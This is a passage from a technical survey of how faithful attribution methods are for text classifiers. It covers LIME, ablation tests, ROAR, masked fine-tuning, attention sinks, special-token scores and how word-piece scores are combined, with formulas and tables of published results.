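LIME also divides credit among cues, but each cue's score can be very small. Suppose a review has k cues, any one of which is enough to decide the label. Shapley values give each cue 1/k. If LIME keeps each token with probability ½ and weights all the altered texts equally, it gives each cue 1/2^(k−1), because a cue makes a difference only when the other k − 1 are all missing. With five cues, each gets 0.2 under Shapley and about 0.06 under LIME. Every word of praise in a repetitive review can therefore have a low score, even though the praise decides the label.

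### Sampling noise

Both methods normally rely on a random sample of altered texts, so their scores vary from run to run. In the two-cue example, each random order gives a cue a contribution of either 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error after m orders is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{m}}$$

which is 0.05 for 100 orders. Halving it takes 400 orders. For a 20-token sentence, even 100 orders require about 1,900 runs of the classifier.

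For LIME with equal weights and a keep probability of ½, the standard error of a token's weight is roughly 2σ/√m, where m is the number of altered texts and σ is the typical distance between the classifier's output and LIME's linear fit. The classifier always gives the same output for the same text, so σ comes from interactions between tokens that a linear model can't represent. With σ = 0.3 and 1,000 altered texts, the standard error is about 0.019 per token and 0.027 for the difference between two tokens. Two words with scores of 0.20 and 0.17 could therefore swap places in the next run. LIME's usual weighting towards the original text increases the error because many samples then count for less.

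Repeating the calculation with several random seeds shows how large the noise is. Using more samples reduces the noise but doesn't make the altered texts more natural.

### Refilling gaps with a language model

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, tested input marginalisation, a form of leave-one-out that refills the gap with BERT's suggestions:

$$s_i = \ell\big(f(x)\big) - \ell\Big(\sum_w p(w \mid x_{\setminus i})\, f(x_{i \to w})\Big), \qquad \ell(p) = \log_2 \frac{p}{1-p}$$

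The sum runs over candidate words w, and $x_{i \to w}$ is the text with w in position i. Pham and colleagues used BERT's ten most likely words. Kim and colleagues proposed the method in 2020 and reported that it beat simpler replacements.

Pham and colleagues compared it with plain deletion in a retraining test. They removed the words each method ranked in the top 10%, 20% or 30% from every SST2 training and validation text, trained five new classifiers on the shortened texts and averaged their accuracy. Lower accuracy means the method ranked more of the useful words at the top. With intact texts, accuracy was 92.6%.

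| Ranking | 10% removed | 20% removed | 30% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out with deletion | 74.6% | 68.9% | 67.9% |
| Input marginalisation | 76.2% | 70.1% | 66.5% |
| Random | 89.2% | 87.8% | 85.6% |

Both methods clearly beat a random ranking, but they barely differ from each other. Pham and colleagues repeated the test with BERT refilling the removed words and got similar results. Only one of the six comparisons was statistically significant (p = 0.037, in favour of deletion), and one such result in six could easily be luck. The results support the study's claim that there is no evidence for refilling single words, but they don't establish that refilling is worse.

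Refilling hides importance because the language model often puts the original word back. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997, so the "removed" word is almost always still there. If p is the probability of the original word and $\bar f$ is the average output with the other candidates, the change in the classifier's probability is

$$f(x) - \big[p\,f(x) + (1-p)\,\bar f\,\big] = (1-p)\big(f(x) - \bar f\,\big)$$

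This can't exceed 1 − p, so the limit for "hot" is 0.0003 however much the classifier relies on it. BERT's first guess matched the original word for 49% of tokens in SST, 59% in e-SNLI (SNLI with human explanations) and 65% in MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset. Its average probability for those matches was at least 0.81, so Pham and colleagues derive a typical limit of 0.19.

That cap applies to differences in probability, but the method reports differences in log-odds. For a confident classifier, a fall in probability from 0.999 to 0.81 is nearly 8 units of log-odds, so a word that BERT predicts with probability 0.81 can still score highly. Scores have to be close to zero only when BERT is almost certain of the word. The scores also changed less than leave-one-out scores when Pham and colleagues randomised the classifier's last layer, which is consistent with this insensitivity to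 the classifier.

A low score for "hot" is reasonable as a measure of how much the word adds to what the rest of the sentence implies, but wrong for a developer who wants to know whether the classifier uses the word. Word frequency may also confound the scores, since many common words, such as articles and prepositions, are easy to guess from context.

Refilling helps more when a method removes many words at once. Deleting one token lowered accuracy by 1 to 5 points across the three tasks, whereas removing about half the tokens, as LIME does, lowered it by 16 to 26 points. When Pham and colleagues used BERT to fill LIME's gaps, accuracy in the retraining test fell from 75.5% to 74.0% with 10% of words removed, and from 77.5% to 70.8% with 30% removed. Refilling didn't improve LIME's agreement with human highlights, but that agreement measures plausibility.

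### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and label flips

Ablation tests turn removal into a score for the attribution itself. Let r be the set of tokens that an attribution ranks highest, and let f be the probability of the class that the model predicted for the full text. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text models, define comprehensiveness as

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r)$$

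Sufficiency keeps only the top tokens:

$$\text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r)$$

If the probability is 0.95 for the full sentence, 0.60 without "likes" and 0.90 for "likes" alone, comprehensiveness is 0.35 and sufficiency is 0.05. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency indicate a better attribution. Sufficiency is negative when the probability is higher for the selected words alone than for the full text. The results depend on the size of r, so Hase and colleagues average over several sizes, removing or keeping between 5% and 50% of the tokens.

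Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict without either being wrong. In the max(a, b) example, one cue alone scores 0 on both, which is perfect for sufficiency and the worst possible for comprehensiveness.

Another measure is the share of tokens that an analyst must remove, in order of score, before the predicted label ŷ changes:

$$\text{flip share} = \frac{1}{n}\min\{k : \text{label}(x \text{ without its top } k \text{ tokens}) \neq \hat y\}$$

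A low share suggests that the ranking found the important tokens. The measure is easy to understand, but it also depends on the classifier's confidence, since a prediction at 0.51 flips more easily than one at 0.99. The classifier must give some label to an empty text, and texts that already have that label may never flip. It is therefore safest to compare rankings on the same texts and report how many of the texts never flipped.

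*Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) uses a related test that removes only one weight at a time. It sets the highest attention weight to zero, does the same separately with another weight chosen at random, and records whether each change flips the decision. In many cases neither change flipped it, even though the models typically spread their attention over ten or fewer sentences, so a single removal often can't distinguish a good ranking from a random one.

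### The out-of-distribution objection

A text with half its words missing is out of distribution, meaning it is unlike the training data. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) showed that models can behave strangely on such text. They repeatedly removed the least important word for as long as the prediction stayed the same. One reading-comprehension model answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. When only "did" remained of the question, the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

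On average, this procedure cut questions to 2.3 words and SNLI hypotheses to 1.5. People couldn't do the tasks with only the remaining words. Their score on the questions fell from 81 to 32, and their accuracy on SNLI's entailment examples fell from 76% to 28%. Even so, "did" would score very well as an explanation on a sufficiency test.

Feng and colleagues attribute the result to overconfidence, because ordinary training never teaches a model to be uncertain about fragments. When they fine-tuned the models to be uncertain about them, the shortest questions grew to 5.0 words and the shortest hypotheses to 2.2, with almost no change in accuracy on intact text. Overconfidence may not explain every case, because a word that looks meaningless to people could be a shortcut the model uses. The procedure also searches for the shortest text that keeps the prediction, so it tends to find extreme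 examples.

Hase and colleagues think that, for a given trained model, the replacement plainly caused the drop. They therefore think critics make too weak an argument when they say, as they often do, that an analyst can't tell whether the drop came from lost information or from unfamiliar text. They are more concerned about what determines the output on the damaged text.

Their example is a BERT classifier that learns sentiment from a dictionary of single words. If the analyst replaces a word with [MASK], the word's score is f(word) − f([MASK]). The dictionary does not contain [MASK], so f([MASK]) depends largely on pretraining, the random seed and the training settings. Every score therefore includes this arbitrary quantity, although people expect an attribution to reflect what the classifier learned from its data.

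Hase and colleagues also found that a method can easily reach a good (low) sufficiency score without any theory of which tokens are important. They allowed each method about 1,000 passes through the model per text. Random search, which tries random subsets of tokens and keeps the best one, beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. With ordinary BERT classifiers on SNLI, random search scored −1.5 percentage points and LIME scored 20.0.

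The objection is much weaker for leave-one-out than for LIME or for ablation tests that remove half the text. Pham and colleagues found that removing one token only slightly reduces accuracy.

### Retraining after removal

One reply is to train a new classifier on the damaged texts so that they are no longer unfamiliar. This is the remove-and-retrain test, or ROAR, which *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced for images. For text, the steps are:

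1. Train a classifier and compute attribution scores for every training and test text.
2. Remove the top-scoring 10% of tokens from each text.
3. Train a new classifier on the altered training texts and measure its accuracy on the altered test texts.
4. Repeat with other percentages and with random tokens.

If removing the top-scoring tokens lowers accuracy more than removing random ones, the attribution has found useful information. The original benchmark repeated training five times for each method and removal level.

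Redundancy is a problem here too. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." If "great" is removed, the new classifier can learn to use "liked", so accuracy stays high even if the attribution was right that "great" mattered.

Madsen and colleagues' recursive version of ROAR computes new scores after each round of retraining. The second classifier relies on "liked", so a faithful attribution should now rank it highly, and the next round removes it. On one dataset of medical records, the gradient method beat random removal only in the recursive version. They replace tokens with [MASK] instead of deleting them so that the text stays the same length.

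They summarise the result as a relative area between curves:

$$\text{RACU} = \frac{\int_0^1 \big(b(t) - p(t)\big)\,dt}{\int_0^1 \big(b(t) - b(1)\big)\,dt}$$

Here p(t) is the performance after masking the top share t of tokens, b(t) is the performance after masking the same share at random, and b(1) is the performance with every token masked. A value of 0 means the attributions rank tokens no better than random, and 100% means that performance drops to b(1) immediately.

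No attribution method scored best across all tasks and models. On SNLI, integrated gradients with a zero baseline scored 57% for RoBERTa but −14% for an older recurrent network. On a synthetic question-answering task, it scored −28% for RoBERTa while the plain gradient scored 34%, although the uncertainty was large. Performance usually dropped most over the first 10% to 20% of tokens, which suggests that the lower ranks are mostly noise.

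Masking can also leak the label. If "bad" is important in negative reviews, ROAR masks it there but may leave it in positive ones. The new classifier can then learn that "bad" indicates a positive review, and its accuracy can rise. This may explain why, in Pham and colleagues' test with LIME, accuracy was higher after removing 30% of words (77.5%) than after removing 20% (75.3%). Madsen and colleagues argue that leakage can make an attribution look less faithful than it is, but not more faithful.

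ROAR has two deeper limitations. It tests a new classifier instead of the one that needs explaining, so its results apply to the architecture and task rather than to the original classifier. It also measures whether the removed tokens carried information about the label, not whether the original classifier used them. For example, a fixed list of sentiment words, made without running any classifier, would probably score well on film reviews.

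Song, Cha and Seo (2023) demonstrate this second problem with image classifiers in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They blurred attribution maps without using the model, so the blurring couldn't add information about how the model works. It still improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another filter that produces smoother maps improved it in 74. The same bias may affect text if an attribution selects whole phrases instead of scattered words, but they didn't test that.

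Madsen and colleagues also left the beginning and end markers out of every ranking to keep the comparison fair. Their results therefore don't show whether high scores on special tokens are faithful.

### Training on masked text

The other response is to train the classifier to handle missing tokens before explaining its predictions. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of each text to every training batch, with only 5% to 50% of its tokens left. This lowered accuracy on intact text by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets and raised accuracy on damaged text by up to 22.9 points. On SNLI, random search's sufficiency worsened from −1.5 to 15.4, apparently because much of its earlier success had come from the classifier's odd behaviour on unfamiliar text.

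In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) found that, with every token masked, RoBERTa fine-tuned in the ordinary way did worse than always guessing the most common class. Masking tokens in half of each fine-tuning batch, at random rates between 0% and 100%, removed this problem without lowering average performance on intact text across 16 datasets.

They also checked the masks that each attribution method produced, since masking the most important words differs from masking words at random. They used a statistical test to compare the model's internal vectors for texts masked this way with those for randomly masked validation texts. Only masked fine-tuning passed consistently, apart from some failures at 100% masking that they attribute to the test itself.

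With the prepared model, they measured the area between the random curve and each method's curve on SST2, without dividing by the maximum. Leave-one-out reached 51.6 points, signed integrated gradients 31.8, and the L2 norm of the gradient 12.2. Signed gradient times input scored −3.7, worse than random. A search that directly optimised the masking order reached 56.4. Leave-one-out's advantage is partly expected, because it uses the same kind of masking as the test.

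This approach lets a developer test the actual classifier without retraining it for every attribution method, but it can't be applied to a classifier already in use. A developer who fine-tunes a copy on masked texts will be explaining the copy instead of the classifier in use.

The 2026 paper *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* turns the idea into a general rule. It calls an attribution faithful only if it meets two conditions. Under "agreement", the scores must predict the effect of an intervention to within a stated tolerance ξ:

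$$|\Delta \ell - \hat{\Delta} \ell| \leq \xi$$

where $\Delta \ell$ is the observed change in the logit and $\hat{\Delta} \ell$ is the change that the scores predict. Under "validity", training must have covered the altered inputs. The paper's own model, Steerling-8B, learns to restore masked tokens at every level of masking, so ablations with its mask token qualify.

Most ordinary classifiers would fail the validity condition for heavy masking. Discarding every such ablation seems too strict, especially when it removes only one token, but the rule is useful because it makes analysts state what the training covered. This matters particularly for special tokens, because removing [CLS] or [SEP] still produces out-of-distribution input if training masked only ordinary words.

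### Circular comparisons

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, point out that an ablation test is itself an attribution method. A common version, AOPC, averages the change in probability over N texts:

$$\text{AOPC}(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[p(\hat y_i \mid x_i) - p(\hat y_i \mid \tilde x_i^{(k)})\Big]$$

where $\tilde x_i^{(k)}$ is text i after changes to its top k% of tokens. If the test deletes just one token, each term is simply that token's leave-one-out score. The test then measures how closely another method agrees with leave-one-out.

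To show the consequence, Ju and colleagues explained one BERT classifier on SST2 with leave-one-out, input marginalisation and HEDGE, which scores a span of words by replacing the rest of the sentence with [PAD]. They then varied how the test altered the text. Higher scores are better in each column.

| Attribution method | Delete top words | Refill top words with BERT | Pad out low-ranked words |
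|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | **0.541** | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Input marginalisation | 0.477 | **0.391** | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | **0.978** |

Each method scores best on the test that most resembles it. Pham and colleagues independently found the same pattern, with deletion tests favouring leave-one-out and tests that refill tokens with BERT favouring input marginalisation. Enguehard's strong results with [MASK] may also reflect a similarity between the method and the test.

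Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't use these tests to rank attribution methods. Their conclusion is convincing when the methods' scores are close, as in the table. Ablation is still useful for narrower questions, such as whether removing a particular word lowers the probability of "positive", because it measures that effect directly. If deletion, [MASK] and refilling all show a large drop, the result probably doesn't depend on how the word was removed. If only refilling shows no drop, the word may have been easy to guess.

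### Controls for an ablation curve

An ablation curve plots the classifier's confidence or accuracy against the share of tokens removed. The curve nearly always falls, so a fall alone is weak evidence that the attribution is right. Three controls help to interpret it.

For a **random ranking**, the analyst removes the same number of tokens at random, in the same way, and averages the results over many draws. In Pham and colleagues' retraining test, removing 10% of words at random lowered accuracy by about 3 points, compared with 18 for leave-one-out. The comparison should use single random rankings rather than the best of many, because Hase and colleagues' random search shows that the best of many can perform well.

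Accuracy after removal also depends on whether the removed parts are scattered or contiguous. When Song and colleagues removed half of each image and retrained, accuracy was 71% if the removed pixels were randomly scattered but 28% if they formed one random block. So if a text attribution selects whole phrases, its control needs to use random phrases of the same length.

As a baseline, the analyst runs the same attribution and ablation on an untrained network with random weights. An attribution can beat a random ranking even there, since leave-one-out will find whichever tokens happen to change that network's output. Only the trained model's improvement over this baseline reflects learning. The untrained network's output may barely change, so it helps to divide each curve by the change after removing every token, unless that total is close to zero. In a ROAR test, the analyst can use the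 untrained network's scores to choose which tokens to remove, then retrain as usual.

**Matched random tokens.** Random tokens removed from ordinary text are mostly punctuation and words such as "the" and "of". An attribution that selects only adjectives could beat this baseline without identifying which adjectives mattered. A stricter control removes, for each selected token, a random token of the same part of speech and similar frequency. This control is a recommendation rather than an established practice. The retraining and masking studies above used plain random tokens, and none tested whether matching improves the evaluation.

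Suppose removing the top tokens lowers the predicted probability by 0.40, removing plain random tokens lowers it by 0.05, and removing matched tokens lowers it by 0.30. Of the 0.35 advantage over random removal, 0.25 comes from choosing the right type of word and only 0.10 from choosing the right words within that type. A small gap between the top and matched tokens doesn't prove the attribution wrong, because the matched tokens may also be important to the classifier. Short texts may not contain a suitable match for every token, so the analyst should report how many went unmatched. [CLS] never has a match, since each text contains only one.

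## Special tokens, punctuation and word pieces

Tokens with no content of their own, such as [SEP], a full stop or the marker that opens a prompt, often receive high attribution scores. Sometimes the model's internal computation does depend on the token. In other cases the score comes from the attribution method or from a setting the analyst chose. Researchers have studied this pattern most closely in attention weights.

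### Attention to separators in BERT

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, ran BERT on 1,000 Wikipedia passages and measured how its 144 attention heads distributed their attention. In layers 6 to 10, over half the attention went to [SEP]. Most passages had 128 tokens, two of them [SEP], so an even spread would have given the separators about 1/64 of the total. Early heads attended heavily to [CLS], and the deepest ones to full stops and commas.

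Clark and colleagues suggest that heads attend to [SEP] as a "no-op" when their function doesn't apply. In one head in layer 8, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that aren't nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. Another possible explanation is that [SEP] gathers a summary of the passage for other positions to read. But [SEP] would then have to attend to the whole passage, and more than 90% of its attention went to itself and the other [SEP].

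They also computed the gradient of BERT's pretraining loss with respect to each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, the gradients for attention to [SEP] were very small, so slightly more or less attention to it would hardly change the output. These gradients measure only the effect of small changes in attention, so they don't show what would happen if [SEP] were removed.

### The vectors behind the weights

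An attention weight is only half of what a head takes from a token. The head's output is

$$y = \sum_j \alpha_j u_j$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight on token j and $u_j$ is the vector the head computes from that token. If $u_j$ is close to zero, a large weight on it adds almost nothing. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore score each token by the length of the weighted vector, $\lVert \alpha_j u_j \rVert$. On this measure the contributions of [CLS], [SEP], full stops and commas in BERT were generally small. For [SEP], weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the two largely cancelled. For ordinary tokens the correlation was −0.06.

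"Effective attention" reaches a similar result by another route. It splits the matrix of attention weights A into two parts, one of which disappears when multiplied by the matrix of value vectors V:

$$AV = (A^{\parallel} + A^{\perp})V = A^{\perp}V$$

The part that remains, $A^{\perp}$, is the effective attention. Its entries can be negative or greater than 1, so they are no longer shares.

A made-up attention head with one-number vectors shows how much the choice of score matters. Suppose the tokens "good", "film" and [SEP] have vectors 2, 1 and 0 and attention weights 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The head's output is the weighted sum, 0.3.

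| Score | good | film | [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Weight times vector length | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Effective attention | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Gradient with respect to the weight | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient with respect to the vector | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Fall in output when the token is removed | 0.19 | 0.08 | −1.2 |

The last row assumes that the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to 1, as softmax would do. Without [SEP], "good" and "film" get 0.5 each and the output rises from 0.3 to 1.5. So [SEP] contributes no content to this head, but it does hold the output down. It would be wrong to conclude from the first row that [SEP] is the main evidence, or from the second that the model ignores [SEP].

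In *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, Sun and Marasović (2021) fine-tuned BERT on five tasks and compared standard attention with effective attention. With effective attention, [SEP] no longer dominated, except on SST2, and punctuation generally lost weight too. [CLS] did not lose weight, whereas Kobayashi and colleagues had found that it contributed little. The two studies used different measures, and only Sun and Marasović used fine-tuned classifiers, so it's hard to say which difference explains the conflicting results for [CLS].

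Effective attention differs from ordinary attention only if some combination of the token vectors cancels out. Having more tokens than vector dimensions guarantees this. A head in the smaller BERT model has 64 dimensions, so for the six tokens of "He likes playing", without padding, the two kinds of attention would normally be identical.

Norm-based scores have a different cost. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words by how common they are, with 1 for the most common, and correlated the ranks with average vector lengths and attention weights:

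| | Vector length | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| Without special tokens, full stops and commas | 0.69 | 0.28 |

Rarer words tend to have longer vectors, and the correlation is almost as strong among ordinary words alone. Correcting attention for vector length therefore lowers the scores of separators but also tends to raise those of rare words. Kobayashi and colleagues interpret the pattern as BERT discounting common, uninformative words. Their interpretation is plausible, but it concerns pretrained BERT in general, so a rare word's high score may have little to do with the classifier's task. The second column shows that pooled correlations can mislead, because a handful of very common tokens with high attention had hidden a modest tendency for rarer words to get more attention.

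### Attention sinks in decoder models

Many current classifiers are large language models that answer a prompt. Most are decoders with a causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. Their attention concentrates on the first token, usually a beginning-of-sequence marker (BOS). *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 200 studies, uses the term "attention sink" only for tokens that receive very high attention but carry little information. A widely discussed explanation is that softmax forces the attention weights to sum to 1, so a head must assign all of its attention even when no token is relevant.

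Larger models can concentrate more attention on the beginning-of-sequence token (BOS). In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 give BOS more than 80% of their attention on average, compared with 78% in the 405-billion-parameter version. They argue that these attention sinks stop a deep network from blending its tokens together until they become indistinguishable. When they changed a single word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the model's internal vectors changed much more if BOS was missing.

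As Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) point out in *BOS Summary*, BOS is the first token and attends only to itself, so its vectors carry no information about the input. BERT's [CLS] also starts out identical for every text, but it then draws on all the other tokens.

Removing BOS can still severely harm a model's performance. Barbero and colleagues trained small models of about 120 million parameters and tested them with and without BOS. Here an attention head counts as a sink if it gives the first token more than 30% of its attention on average.

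| Training | Input | Sink heads | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOS always first | With BOS | 90.84% | 2.69 |
| BOS always first | Without BOS | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| No BOS | With a marker in front | 65.10% | 2.69 |
| No BOS | Without a marker | 65.15% | 2.70 |

When loss rises from 2.69 to 7.56, the typical probability of the correct next token falls from about 1 in 15 to 1 in 1,900. Leave-one-out would therefore give BOS a very large score in the first model and probably almost none in the second, where any first token can act as the sink. Neither score would be evidence about sentiment. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) leaves BOS untouched in its ablations because altering it would mainly measure damage to the sink.

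Gradients can also pile up at the first token. In the invented head, the gradient with respect to [SEP]'s vector equals its attention weight, 0.8, although the gradient with respect to that weight is zero. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, derive the general version for one head:

$$\nabla_{u_s} \mathcal{L} = \sum_{t \geq s} \alpha_{ts}\, g_t$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss, $\alpha_{ts}$ is the attention from position t to position s, and $g_t$ is the gradient at the head's output at t. If every later position attends to a token, that token receives gradient from all of them. In several models of up to 9 billion parameters, the gradient norm at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average over the next 31 tokens.

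Chen and colleagues measured this at the normalised input to attention layers and combined gradients over a whole batch before taking norms. That order may raise the norm for a marker that is identical in every text, because its gradients can add up where those of varied words cancel. They also found that the huge activations at the first token shrink the gradient again as it passes back through normalisation. The effect may therefore be much smaller, or absent, when an analyst explains a class score at the input embeddings. But a plain gradient norm taken inside the network should not count as evidence that the classifier relies on BOS.

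Attention sinks don't all have the same cause. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink in that model to three interacting components and notes that other models have sinks despite lacking one or another of them, so a correction that works for one architecture may fail on another.

### How the analyst sets the special-token share

Integrated gradients gives [CLS] an attribution of exactly zero if the baseline keeps the token. If the baseline replaces it, [CLS] can receive much of the attribution. For example, if a classifier needs both [CLS] and a sentiment word and behaves like the product function f = x₁x₂, [CLS] would receive 50%.

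The layer at which gradients are taken matters just as much. A BERT classifier uses only the final [CLS] vector, so gradients at the output of the last layer put 100% of the attribution on [CLS] for every text.

For decoders, replacing BOS in the baseline creates another problem. The model then runs with a corrupted BOS at early points on the path, and some of the attribution may reflect the model's recovery as BOS is restored. Keeping BOS in the baseline is safer, as long as the report explains that BOS scores zero because of this setting.

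LIME usually removes words from the raw text, and the tokeniser then adds [CLS] and [SEP] to every altered version. Because these special tokens never vary, any effect they have goes into the intercept $w_0$, and they receive no score. A LIME heatmap without separators is therefore not evidence that the classifier ignores them.

Analysts who don't want special tokens in a heatmap can hold them fixed while computing the scores, delete their scores afterwards, or delete them and rescale the rest. The earlier scores for "He likes playing" show the effect of the last two:

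| Treatment | Score of "likes" | Sum of signed scores | Sum of absolute scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all six tokens | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Delete [CLS] and [SEP] afterwards | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Delete them and rescale | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Deleting scores afterwards breaks completeness, because the word scores sum to 0.50 while the output changed by only 0.40. Rescaling keeps the order of the words but hides how much was deleted. If special tokens held 98% of the mass in another text, rescaling would multiply its word scores by 50 and make them look as reliable as the scores here.

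Holding the special tokens fixed measures how the words change the output when those tokens are present. This requires a new computation and can change how the words rank. It is usually the best choice for finding out which words matter, but checking whether the method favours separators requires the full set of scores.

### Chat templates and skip lists

A chat model's prompt contains many more markers than [CLS] and [SEP]. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, publish a "skip list" for Llama 3.1 and 3.2. It contains the marker that begins the text, the two that open and close a speaker's header, the one that ends a turn, and two tokeniser artefacts for line breaks and arrows. The researchers hold these tokens fixed when perturbing the prompt and exclude them when comparing attributions.

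Publishing the list of skipped tokens lets others repeat the choice, but it is still unclear whether punctuation was skipped. The main text gives punctuation as an example of a skipped token, whereas the appendix with the list states that the main experiments did not exclude standard punctuation. Skipping punctuation could noticeably change the results on short questions.

The list also leaves in ordinary template words, such as "Question:" and "Choose the most plausible answer". Admoni and colleagues use rank correlation to compare the attributions for a model's answer with those for its explanation. Both prompts contain the same instructions, so template words that score similarly in both could raise the correlation regardless of the question.

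There is some evidence that such words score highly. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) reports scores for five models on three prompts. In a prompt with the labels "Sentence" and "Question", both labels scored highly across the models. These scores may be faithful, since the labels help a model identify the task. However, three prompts are too few to estimate how common the pattern is.

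A model can need template tokens that carry no evidence about the text. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) uses language models as sentiment classifiers that must answer "Positive" or "Negative". For Llama, it appends the header that marks the start of the assistant's reply, because otherwise the model might not answer in the required format during deletion tests. Mistral didn't need this. If an ablation removed Llama's header, the probability of "Positive" might collapse only because the model had stopped answering the question. Computing attributions for the difference between the "Positive" and "Negative" logits reduces this problem, since losing the answer format should lower both.

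### Punctuation in natural language inference

Punctuation is harder to dismiss than template markers, because an exclamation mark can be evidence of sentiment. In *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) fine-tuned DistilBERT on e-SNLI, where punctuation should matter little, and took the four highest-scoring tokens for each of 9,842 test pairs. Punctuation made up roughly 10% of these tokens for integrated gradients, gradient times input, and a version of integrated gradients multiplied by the input. The plain gradient, LIME and a variant of SHAP did not show this preference for punctuation. Ramnath and colleagues had earlier found a similar share, 10%, for integrated gradients in question answering.

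Kamp and colleagues think the attribution method is responsible. Each input normally has two sentences that both end in a full stop, so full stops can hardly reveal the label. Kamp and colleagues suggest that some methods find the approximate location of a signal but not the exact word.

The comparison across methods supports them, because the model and texts were the same throughout. But 10% isn't obviously too high. The reported average length is 24.4 tokens. If that is the length of the joined pair, two full stops alone make up 8% of the tokens, and the enrichment ratio is only about 1.2. Perhaps these three methods select punctuation at close to the rate at which it occurs in the texts, and the other methods select it less often.

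The argument also doesn't rule out the model entirely. BERT's deepest heads attend heavily to full stops, and DistilBERT may do the same without getting any information about the label from them. A developer can at least check whether the full stops are as uninformative as they look by counting how many hypotheses with each label lack one. Training on random labels, covered later, tests for such preferences more directly.

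### From word pieces to words

Tokenisers split uncommon words into pieces, so a word-level heatmap needs a rule for combining the pieces' scores. Suppose BERT's tokeniser splits "ailments" into ai + ##lm + ##ents, with scores of 0.15, −0.05 and 0.20, while "pain" is a single token with a score of 0.25.

| Rule | "ailments" | "pain" | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.30 | 0.25 | ailments |
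| Mean | 0.10 | 0.25 | pain |
| Maximum | 0.20 | 0.25 | pain |
| First piece only | 0.15 | 0.25 | pain |
| Sum of absolute values | 0.40 | 0.25 | ailments |

When combining word-piece scores into a word score, only the signed sum preserves additivity, so that if the token scores add up to the change in output, the word scores do too. Ghosh (2025) sums SHAP scores for this reason in *Explaining News Bias Detection*. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024) suggest the mean as one option in *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability*. For attention weights, Sun and Marasović used the first piece.

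Combining attention weights for word pieces into weights for whole words takes two rules. Clark and colleagues summed the attention going to a word's pieces and averaged the attention coming from them, so that the attention from each word still sums to 1. Only about 8% of the words in their data were split, but the share could be far higher in medical or legal text.

Summing the piece scores favours words with many pieces. If every piece's score were drawn independently from the same normal distribution around zero, the average absolute score of a three-piece word would be 1.73 times that of a one-piece word under the sum, 1.66 times under the largest absolute score, and 0.58 times under the mean. The mean therefore pushes split words down. Rare words tend to have more pieces, so any of these rules could introduce a frequency confound.

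Summing can also give a split word too little credit. Suppose either "ailments" or "pain" is enough for the classifier to predict "medical", but "ailments" has an effect only when all three of its pieces are present. In a Shapley calculation over the four tokens, "pain" changes the prediction unless it is added last, so it gets ¾. The three pieces share the remaining ¼. If the calculation treats each word as a single player instead, each gets ½. Summing the pieces preserves the total but halves the credit for "ailments", only because the tokeniser split it.

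*More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) describes scoring larger units, such as sentences, either by adding up their token scores or by dropping each unit as a whole. Amara and colleagues similarly propose treating the pieces of a word as a single player. For perturbation methods, removing a word's pieces together is the better default because it avoids unnatural fragments such as "ai ##ents" and needs fewer runs of the classifier. For integrated gradients, the signed sum of the pieces' scores is still the sensible choice.

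### Simple checks

Moving a special token or swapping it with another token separates the effect of its identity from that of its position. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, 2026) swapped BOS with the 16th token in 100 Wikipedia texts. The table gives the share of heads whose average attention to a position exceeded 30%.

| Model | First position, BOS there | First position, BOS moved | 16th position, BOS there |
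|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93% | 92% | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99% | 89% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 98% | 17% | 64% |

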